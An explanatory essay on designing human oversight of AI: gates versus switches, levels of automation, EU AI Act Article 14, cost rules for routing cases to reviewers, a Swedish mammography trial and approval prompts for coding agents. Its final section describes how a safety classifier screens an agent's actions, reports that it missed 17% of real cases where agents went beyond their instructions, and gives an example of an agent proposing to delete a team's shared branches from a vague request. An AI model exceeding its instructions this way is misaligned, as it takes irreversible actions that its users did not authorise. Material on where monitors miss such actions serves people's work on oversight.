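# Human in the Loop as a Design Concept: Turning Oversight of AI into Concrete Decisions

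## What "human in the loop" means and what it leaves undecided

Human in the loop is an arrangement in which an automated system does part of a job and nothing takes effect until a person has contributed or approved. Companies and lawmakers turn to it when an AI system screens job applicants, reads medical scans or spends money, because it seems to ensure that a person will catch the system's mistakes. In a related arrangement, human on the loop, the system acts by default, but a person can stop, change or override it. Both terms are older than today's AI, and both leave most of the design decisions to the people who build the system.

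Suppose a shop lets an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools) handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can refund their cards. The owner's only written policy is that a human stays in the loop. At two in the morning, a customer writes that a €60 kettle arrived broken.

The owner's one line doesn't tell the developer enough to build the system. The developer still has to know whether a person checks every refund or only some, since each check takes time and most refunds are fine, and whether the check happens before the money leaves or the next day. The reviewer, who checks the agent's proposal and can accept, change or reject it, might be the owner, a part-time assistant or a contractor who does the same for forty other shops. They might see the customer's photo of the kettle and two years of orders, or just an amount and a recommendation.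 They might be able to offer a replacement, or only to click yes or no. They might have a day to decide or thirty seconds. If they don't answer, either the customer waits until someone is awake or the agent pays anyway, which means that on most nights no one reviews its refunds before they go out.

The owner could settle these points in dozens of ways that all fit the policy as written. Some designs would stop most bad refunds, while others would attach a person's name to payments they had no real chance to prevent.

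### Where the phrase comes from

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback loop, in which a controller measures something, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In many early control systems a person carried out one of these steps, so the loop could not run without them. By the early 1960s, writers on automatic control were treating the human operator as one component of a servomechanism, a device that uses feedback to drive a machine to a desired position.

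Simulation engineers use "human in the loop" for any simulation with a live person in it, such as a flight simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration has tested new air traffic procedures by having controllers direct simulated traffic. Including a person introduces human error, which is often what the engineers want to study, but it also makes a run impossible to repeat exactly.

The phrase became politically important in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted such weapons into three classes: a human must start the weapon's action (in the loop), a human may abort it (on the loop), or no human takes part (out of the loop). Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the distinction bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful, so the wording had consequences for weapons well before people applied it to office software.

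In machine learning, the phrase also covers people who label a model's training examples, which is a different activity from supervising a system in use.

### Levels and stages of automation

By the late 1970s, research on undersea vehicles had given engineers a finer vocabulary than "in" and "on" the loop. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. Divers were reaching their limits, and no robot could do one-off jobs alone, so the practical course was to give operators some help from a computer while they kept responsibility for planning and the larger decisions. In one system then under development at MIT, an operator could record a series of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, let the computer run them, and take control at any moment by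 pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. People usually cite it in a condensed form. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At levels 7 to 9 the person hears about the action only afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only if the computer decides they should at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

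The shop could put its agent at almost any of these levels. At level 4 the agent recommends a refund and an employee makes the payment by hand. At level 5 the employee clicks a button and the agent pays. At level 7 the agent pays and sends the employee an email.

The ladder was a reply to the idea that a system is either automated or not, which was common at the time according to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Before the ladder, the standard tool was Fitts's 1951 list of what "men" and "machines" each do better, which helps designers assign whole tasks but doesn't cover sharing a task. Critics later complained that the ladder didn't guide designers on which level to choose. Sheridan replies in the book that the ladder in the 1978 report was never meant to. That seems fair, but it means nobody can justify a design by pointing to its level.

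A second, deeper complaint is that a single ladder leaves no room for systems that have both more automation and more human control. The refund agent could pay every claim by itself while the owner sets the limits, sees each payment as it happens and can reverse any of them with one click. That shop would be more automated than one where a clerk types in refunds from a paper form, and its owner would arguably have more control.

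*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of the problem by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the kettle example, the agent acquires information when it reads the message and pulls up the order, and analyses it when it works out whether the claim fits the shop's rules and looks honest. The remaining stages, deciding on a refund and sending the money, could each be done by the agent or a person.

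Researchers still use the four stages. A 2026 review, *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, applies them to AI tools that check patients' medication lists. For these tools, the first stage is gathering the medication data, the second is finding discrepancies, and the third is working out what to do about each one. The fourth would be updating the list and telling the care team, which the review treats as outside the core task.

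The shop's policy doesn't show how much an employee's decision can depend on the agent's earlier work. An employee who approves every refund takes part in the third stage. If the agent has handled the first two alone, the employee is judging a case that the agent put together, and will decide without seeing any photograph that the agent failed to attach.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux think the spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop is no longer useful, and they define the two positions by causation instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output unless someone outside it intervenes, and the person can prevent, change or override that output or the process itself. They call the first position a gate and the second a switch.

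By this distinction, the old ladder has a break between levels 5 and 6. An approval requirement is a gate, because nothing happens without approval, while a veto window is a switch, because the action goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. On the ladder, this change is one small step towards automation, the same size as the step from a short list to a single suggestion. But if nobody at the shop responds at two in the morning, the kettle refund waits under an approval requirement and goes through under a veto window.

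The test also applies regardless of what a control is called. An approval screen that approves automatically after ten minutes is a veto window, because the output takes effect unless someone stops it. A routine sign-off that nobody has refused in years is still a gate, as long as the output cannot take effect without it.

Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a switch can work. The person can watch the system during operation and intervene at once. They can review its behaviour afterwards, say from a weekly log, and correct how it acts in future. Or they can set limits in advance and revise them as they learn how the system behaves. Only intervention during operation can change the individual decision at hand. It still counts as intervention during operation if there is a delay, as when the shop holds all refunds until a manager has had an evening to stop the bad ones.

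| Arrangement in the shop | What the employee does | What happens if the employee never looks |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Approves each refund before payment | No refund goes out |
| Switch during operation | Can cancel a refund within an hour | The agent pays after the hour |
| Switch afterwards | Reads a weekly log and adjusts the agent's settings | Every payment stands and the settings never change |
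| Switch in advance | Sets a cap on refunds and revises it from time to time | The agent goes on paying up to the old cap |

Every design choice constrains what a system does later. For Baum and Laux, whether a limit set in advance counts as human involvement or ordinary design depends partly on whether people can still revise it. A cap that the shop can inspect and change while the agent is in service counts as human involvement, but one that nobody can revisit during the system's life is just a feature of the product. They expect this kind of control to matter more for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to review individual actions, though they have yet to develop that argument in full.

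One ordinary design fits neither definition. Suppose the agent pays refunds under €50 by itself and asks an employee about the rest. The employee isn't in the loop for refunds as a whole, because the small ones go out without them, and isn't on the loop either, because the large ones don't go out by default. Baum and Laux address this by defining each process carefully. Small refunds are one process and large refunds another, so each gets its own answer. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole product has a human in the loop.

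In their example of a car, the driver holds three roles on the same trip. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so for lane changes the driver is a gate. It picks its own route around traffic but lets the driver override it, so for routing the driver is a switch during operation. It brakes by itself in an emergency, too quickly for anyone to intervene, but the driver may be able to adjust how sensitive the braking is, which makes the driver a switch in advance. Baum and Laux see a risk in combining these roles, because somebody who has to act to keep a process running is poorly placed to judge it from outside.

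Not everyone sorts the arrangements this way. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. They treat the AI system as a program and the person as an "oracle", an outside source that the program can query. A query counts as real only if the answer could lead the program to more than one output, and a bare power to stop the program doesn't count. This yields three set-ups:

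- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The program computes the same function of its input whoever is watching (a total function), and the person can only halt it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In the theory's terms this is a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand. This is a Turing reduction.

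They illustrate the difference with a route planner. It can offer the driver one route to accept or reject. It can offer several, labelled fastest or most fuel-efficient, and let the driver pick. Or the driver can type that they want to visit their sibling, and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, then perhaps suggests the train.

Suppose an employee can only click yes or no on a refund, and "no" simply stops the payment. For Baum and Laux, this employee is in the loop because no money moves without them. For Chiodo and colleagues, the same employee is doing trivial monitoring, which they match with being on the loop. I don't think either side is wrong, because the first scheme is based on whether anything happens without the person and the second on whether the person can shape what happens. A shop that wants its reviewer to be useful needs to settle both questions.

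Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where safety matters, because each real query is another chance to notice a problem and bring in human judgement. But each query also adds branches to what the system might do, which makes its behaviour harder to foresee and explain. This argument is based on the structure of the computation, so a designer can use it to identify what opportunities a reviewer gets, but experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers use them well.

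Other writers build a recommendation into their definitions. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) ties "in the loop" to high- and medium-risk systems and "on the loop" to low-risk ones. That may be sound advice, but as a definition it leaves no term for a high-risk system that acts by default while a person watches, which is the case that most needs one.

Neither a gate nor a switch guarantees that the person checks the AI's work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it, and it can turn an approval step into a formality. An employee who clicks "approve" on two hundred refunds in a row without reading them is still a gate in the causal sense. Baum and Laux say that such a person is not overseeing anything, and they argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people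 better than a gatekeeper who approves everything.

Baum and Laux also ask how the reviewer arrives at a judgement. A radiologist who reads a scan and the patient's history could in principle reach a view without the AI's marks on the image. A surgeon using an augmented-reality display that draws tissue boundaries over the body could not form the same judgement without it. The radiologist can therefore serve as an independent check, while the surgeon largely sees what the system shows, including its errors. This dependence can also develop slowly. In another of their examples, a clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system in intensive care comes to see patients' risks as the system does, and continues to do so even when overriding it.

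Human oversight, in the usual broad sense, means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and intervene in it to reduce harm, and it can use a gate or a switch. Baum and Laux use the term more narrowly, for an overseer who always stands outside the default chain of decisions and is prepared and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. The narrow sense is useful because it stops a company from counting a sign-off as oversight merely because the sign-off exists. But it is awkward when describing a careful reviewer who approves each case, since that reviewer is part of the default chain, and most law and engineering use the broad sense.

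### Article 14 as an example of a principle

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

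The Act divides the work between the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. For the refund agent these would be a software company and the shop. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

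- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

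In Baum and Laux's terms, the last two items are switches. The article requires a gate only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider the double check disproportionate.

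How much oversight is enough depends on one clause, which requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. Outside the biometric case, the article does not specify which outputs a person must check, whether the check comes before or after the output takes effect, what the screen must show, how long the person gets, or what happens if they do nothing. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, but not that they resist it.

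Chiodo and colleagues consider this a fault, because the law does not account for how differently the possible set-ups behave. But the same article has to cover both software that ranks job applicants and software inside regulated products, and a procedure exact enough for one would probably be wrong for the other. Providers and deployers therefore have to settle the open questions, and in practice so does whoever writes the guidance. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has a guideline on this one article that runs to more than thirty pages.

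The duties have not yet taken effect because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the rules for high-risk systems now apply in two steps. The first, on 2 December 2027, covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The second, on 2 August 2028, covers AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. A shop's refund agent would most likely fall outside both groups, so its owner will have to settle the details without Article 14's list as a starting point.

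## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Routing is the rule that determines which cases go to a reviewer and which proceed without one. For the shop's refund agent, this means which refunds an employee checks.

### When a review is worth its cost

Take a shop that sells in US dollars and uses the same kind of refund agent. Whether an employee should check a refund depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent's decision is wrong;
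- L, the loss if a wrong decision goes through;
- d, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer stops;
- c, the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay;
- w, the chance of a wrong override, in which the reviewer rejects or changes a correct decision;
- K, the cost of a wrong override, such as losing a customer who deserved the money.

Without a review, the expected loss on a refund is p·L. With a review, the shop always pays c. It still loses L if the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, which has probability p·(1 − d). If the agent is right, which has probability 1 − p, the reviewer may spoil a good decision, at an expected cost of w·K. The review pays when these costs add up to less than p·L:

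c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·w·K < p·L

Collecting the terms in L on one side gives the rule:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·w·K

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs on average.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Each review costs $3. The reviewer also overrides 5% of the correct decisions, at a cost of $40 each time. The expected cost of a review, on the right side, is then $3 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $40, or $4.96. The expected saving, on the left side, is 0.02 × 0.6 × L, or 0.012·L. Review therefore saves money only when an error costs more than about $413. Most kettles cost less than that, so this shop would lose money by checking every refund.

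If the catch rate drops to 0.136, a measured figure explained in the next section, and everything else stays the same, the left side shrinks to 0.00272·L and review pays only when an error costs more than about $1,824. A policy of sending every refund above $500 to a person would pay with the better reviewer, but with the worse one it would lose money on every refund between $500 and $1,824. To decide which refunds to review, the shop therefore needs to know how well its reviewers catch errors as well as how much an error would cost.

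Wrong overrides account for $1.96 of the $4.96. Even if the better reviewer worked for free, checking refunds would do more harm than good when an error costs less than about $163.

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, though an employee probably catches less on the two-hundredth refund of the day than on the first. It also doesn't specify whether L includes the customer's loss or only the shop's. That choice matters a good deal, and a later section covers it.

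The 2% error rate is an average over all refunds. If the shop can pick out a group of refunds in which 20% of the decisions are wrong, the break-even loss in that group falls to about $38. Most routing methods try to find such a group.

### Routing by the model's confidence

Many AI systems attach a score to each output that can be used to estimate how likely the output is to be wrong. Chow's *reject option* is the classic way to use such a score. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. The best strategy, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises it, is to decline whenever the expected loss from classifying the item exceeds the loss from declining.

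Chow's rule is the shop's rule with a perfect reviewer, for whom d is 1 and w is 0. The rule then reduces to p·L > c, so a review pays when p is greater than c/L. For a $100 refund and a $3 review, the threshold is a 3% chance of error. With an imperfect reviewer, the threshold becomes (c + w·K)/(d·L + w·K), which is about 8% for the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and about 32% for the one who catches 13.6%. For a $1,000 refund and the better reviewer, it drops below 1%. The right cut-off on the agent's score therefore depends on both the reviewer and the size of the refund.

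Under Chow's rule, a model hands over the cases that are hard for it. These may be just as hard for a person, as when the customer's photograph is too blurred to show any damage. In *learning to defer*, also called algorithmic triage, engineers instead train the system on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it hands over the cases in which a person is likely to do better than the model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, object that these methods ignore how people react to the routing. An employee who knows that the agent passes on only doubtful refunds may read them more suspiciously, and the employee's past decisions would then be a poor guide to new ones.

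Both methods work best with a calibrated score, one that matches how often the system is right. If a calibrated agent scores a group of refunds as 90% likely to be correct, 90% of them are correct. An organisation can calibrate a raw score if it has enough past cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues did this with an AI model's scores for about 42,000 true and false statements. They sorted the scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. The correction goes out of date when the mix of cases changes, so somebody has to repeat it.

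Errors in the score affect which decisions go to a person. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of output. The shop might use one threshold for the agent's decisions to pay and another for its decisions to refuse.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If 2% of a shop's refund decisions are wrong, an agent that scored every decision as 98% likely to be correct would be perfectly calibrated. But its scores would be useless for choosing which refunds go to a person, because they would all be the same.

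### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A system with Chow's reject option either answers or hands the case over. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, dealt with software that offers help nobody has requested, which can also stay silent. The main example was LookOut, an email assistant from Microsoft Research that could help to schedule a meeting after the user opened a message. The assistant can't be sure that the user wants a meeting. It estimates a probability q from the evidence, such as the text of the message, and compares the expected utility of its options. For acting, this is:

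EU(act) = q·u(act, wanted) + (1 − q)·u(act, unwanted)

Doing nothing and asking the user have formulas of the same form. Each gives a straight line as q rises from 0 to 1, and the software picks whichever option is highest at the current q. Typically that means doing nothing when q is low, acting when q is high, and asking in between. Some invented utilities show how the thresholds come out:

| Option | User wants the meeting scheduled | User doesn't want it |
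|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 100 |
| Ask first | 80 | 70 |
| Act | 100 | 0 |

With these numbers, the assistant should stay silent if q is below about 38%, ask if it is between 38% and 78%, and act if it is higher. Suppose the user is busy, which makes asking worth 20 points less whatever the answer. Asking is then never the best option, and the assistant should switch directly from silence to action at about 59%. Horvitz allowed for such changes by letting the utilities depend on things like where the user's attention is and how much of the screen is free.

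This differs from the common practice of having a system refer a case to a person whenever its confidence is low. If a customer's message only faintly suggests that they want a refund, the agent should usually neither act on it nor interrupt an employee. Horvitz also filed a patent in April 1999 on choosing between acting automatically and suggesting an action that goes ahead only if the user approves. The suggested action is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, so such software chooses case by case whether a person is in the loop.

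LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since an unwanted calendar window takes a second to close. The same formula applies to an agent that can delete files or send money, but a wrong action then has such low utility that the agent must be nearly certain before it acts alone.

### Confident errors and how to catch them

The most serious objection to routing by confidence is that the system never sends its high-confidence errors to a person. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, 1,000 of every 100,000 decisions scored as 99% likely to be right are wrong, and nobody reviews them. The problem is worse when someone is trying to fool the system, because a fraudster who has learned what a convincing claim looks like will get a high score.

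Breast screening provides some evidence of how much this choice matters. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. In a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, only about 45% of interval cancers had received the AI's highest risk score. The share was nearly the same for an older and a newer version of the software. Giving extra attention only to examinations with the highest score would have left out more than half of these cancers.

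That figure overstates what extra attention could have achieved, because many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier image. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening.

The usual reply to the objection is to add triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a scheme for AI agents in which some rules block dangerous actions, others let low-risk actions through, and all other actions wait for a person. The paper classifies actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage the action does if it is wrong). In the shop's rule, both help estimate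 L before anyone knows whether the decision is wrong. For example, L is small for store credit that the shop can cancel for a week and large for a bank transfer to a new account abroad.

When an action can be reversed, the shop can also review it afterwards, so the action doesn't have to wait. This only helps if somebody checks in time. If a credit can be cancelled for a week but nobody reads the log for a month, it is as final as a bank transfer. Huang and Zhou also warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier a burden to maintain.

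A consequence trigger should rest on facts that the model doesn't have to judge, such as the amount of a refund or the age of the customer's account. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe an AI system whose trigger does depend on the model's judgment. The system processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags those it can't handle, including any that might be serious. If it rates a serious case as non-serious with high confidence, the case passes both the consequence check and the confidence check.

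Random checks include cases that the triggers miss. The shop sends, say, 2% of all refunds to an employee regardless of score or size. This stops at most 2% of errors. The checks mainly serve to estimate the error rate among cases that nobody would otherwise see, and to provide new answers for calibrating the score. A small sample can make the error rate look lower than it is. If 1% of the unchecked refunds are wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no errors, and a reviewer who catches only 60% of errors will often report none even when the sample contains one.

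A shop with one employee who has time for 30 reviews a day may prefer to rank its refunds and send the top 30. Ranking by confidence needs only a score that puts the cases in the right order, so calibration matters less. But the most doubtful cases aren't always the best use of the employee's time. Under the cost rule, the benefit of a review, before subtracting the cost of the review itself, is p·d·L − (1 − p)·w·K. With the better reviewer, that benefit is about $10 for a $2,000 refund with a 1% chance of error and about $4.40 for a $50 refund with a 20% chance. The large refund should go first, although the agent is far more confident about it. Ranking by benefit therefore requires calibrated probabilities. Ranking also fixes the amount of review in advance, so the employee checks 30 cases whether there are two errors that day or two hundred.

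### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested routing by rank on a large scale. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although many countries are short of breast radiologists. The trial tested whether an AI score could determine which examinations need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

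In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The score ranks examinations, because its makers set it so that roughly a tenth should fall on each level. Lång and colleagues report that in the first 80,000 women, about 7% of the AI group's examinations scored 10.

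The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks over suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The riskiest 1% of examinations carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed on 342 examinations, which went to standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). These failures therefore got more human review than usual, which is a sensible default for any routing system.

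Hernström and colleagues reported the detection rates and workload for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results on interval cancers in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
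| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because they reveal what screening missed. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement narrowly passed. This doesn't establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be chance. The rise in sensitivity, however,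 was statistically significant.

In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10, one for every 212 that scored 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. A second reading costs about the same whatever the score, so second readings of low-scoring examinations were by far the worst value.

A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial is evidence for going from two readers to one, but it didn't test screening without a radiologist. Lång and colleagues wanted a radiologist to make the final decision on every recall, partly because the legal position of an AI system that reads alone is uncertain.

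It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from routing, because the trial changed the number of readers and gave radiologists the scores and marks at the same time. An earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations should therefore have lowered detection slightly. Detection rose instead, so the scores and marks probably explain the extra cancers found, while the routing saved the labour. A third group with routing but no marks could have tested this.

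Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, did all the reading at one unit in Malmö. The trial also covered only one screening round, according to AJMC (2026), the news site of a US journal on managed care. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe, and one round can't rule that out.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI to add human review. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A confident miss by the AI does little harm in this design because two people have already looked at the images, but both radiologists still have to read every examination.

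### Automating, deferring or assisting

The MASAI trial compared two complete arrangements. Agarwal and colleagues set out to compare three options for each case separately: the AI decides alone, a person decides alone, or a person decides after seeing the AI's assessment. They chose fact-checking because ordinary people can do it and the right answers are known.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true. They could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The researchers used the results to estimate a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where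 V(x) is lower than that, automating the decision gives more correct answers.

People with the AI's help got 73.5% of statements right, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%. The gap between them varied widely with the AI's stated probability. When the AI put a statement at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. They also made less effort when the AI gave a confident rating, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it put at 50%.

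In the second stage, in September 2024, new participants worked under five policies. The researchers had used the first stage to predict how accurate each policy would be, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy. In the table, human time is an average over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
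| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its score | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its score | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with a rough three-level signal | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, without any signal | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

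The best policies left the confident cases to the AI and the doubtful ones to people. Showing people the score on the doubtful cases added 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and slowed them down. The score mattered much more when a person had to decide every case, and there a simple three-level signal worked as well as the exact number. A shop that requires a human decision on every refund should therefore show the agent's assessment, but a shop that automates the confident cases may gain little from showing it on the rest.

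An earlier working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz reached a similar conclusion about radiologists. According to its abstract, as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), it is best to assign cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists can learn to use that help better. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers gave their own information too much. Assisted radiologists did well in MASAI, but that doesn't contradict the paper's conclusion, because MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone.

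The fact-checking experiment counts every error equally, but some errors lose a shop more money than others. A policy that maximises the number of correct answers would leave a $5,000 refund to the agent whenever the agent was confident. Under the cost rule, the same refund might well be worth reviewing, if the reviewer is good enough.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the effect of using a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web search, it correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements by itself. The best policy would still send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the gain over full automation would be only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every case after seeing the model's score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, because they would too often overrule the model when it was right. This calculation assumes that people respond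 to a given score from the new model as they did to the same score from GPT-4o in 2024. If they have since become more willing to follow an AI's advice, they would overrule it less often but also catch fewer of its confident errors.

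## Approving the actions of AI agents

The refund agent takes one action that matters in each case. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, may take hundreds of actions in a session. Most are harmless, but one could wipe a database. The usual safeguard is the approval prompt, a request that a person must accept or reject before the agent acts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Much of the evidence on how well people answer these prompts comes from coding agents.

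### From proposal to execution

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks the ones that look old, and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's incident log.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the programmer would now get an approval prompt. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the action instead. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and recent versions use it on every plan. Apart from some exceptions for especially sensitive actions, Anthropic documents this order of checks:

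1. The program compares the action with the user's standing rules, which are permissions set in advance (allow, ask or never) for a whole class of actions. A "never" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule lets it run.
2. If no rule matches, the program lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder.
3. The second model, called the classifier, judges everything else.
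4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The command to delete the branches would reach the classifier, which should block it because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The programmer gets a notification and can approve the blocked action so the agent may retry it.

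After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In an unattended run, nobody can approve actions, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

For a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), the prompt shows a brief description, the command, and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. In Baum and Laux's terms, the prompt is a gate. In auto mode, most actions need no response from a person, so the programmer has only switches, such as writing rules beforehand or interrupting the agent while it works.

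The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left these out so that the agent can't argue for a bad action and an attacker's text can't reach the classifier directly. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's early tests, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its staff were using. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

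In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can fully solve this problem, because the request often doesn't specify what the user wants. They also note that none of the 21 products they studied used a model to infer the user's intent. That count, from April 2026, is already out of date, but the argument still explains why a system might ask the user about an unclear permission even when its classifier is good at detecting danger.

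### Approving an action, a plan or a class of actions

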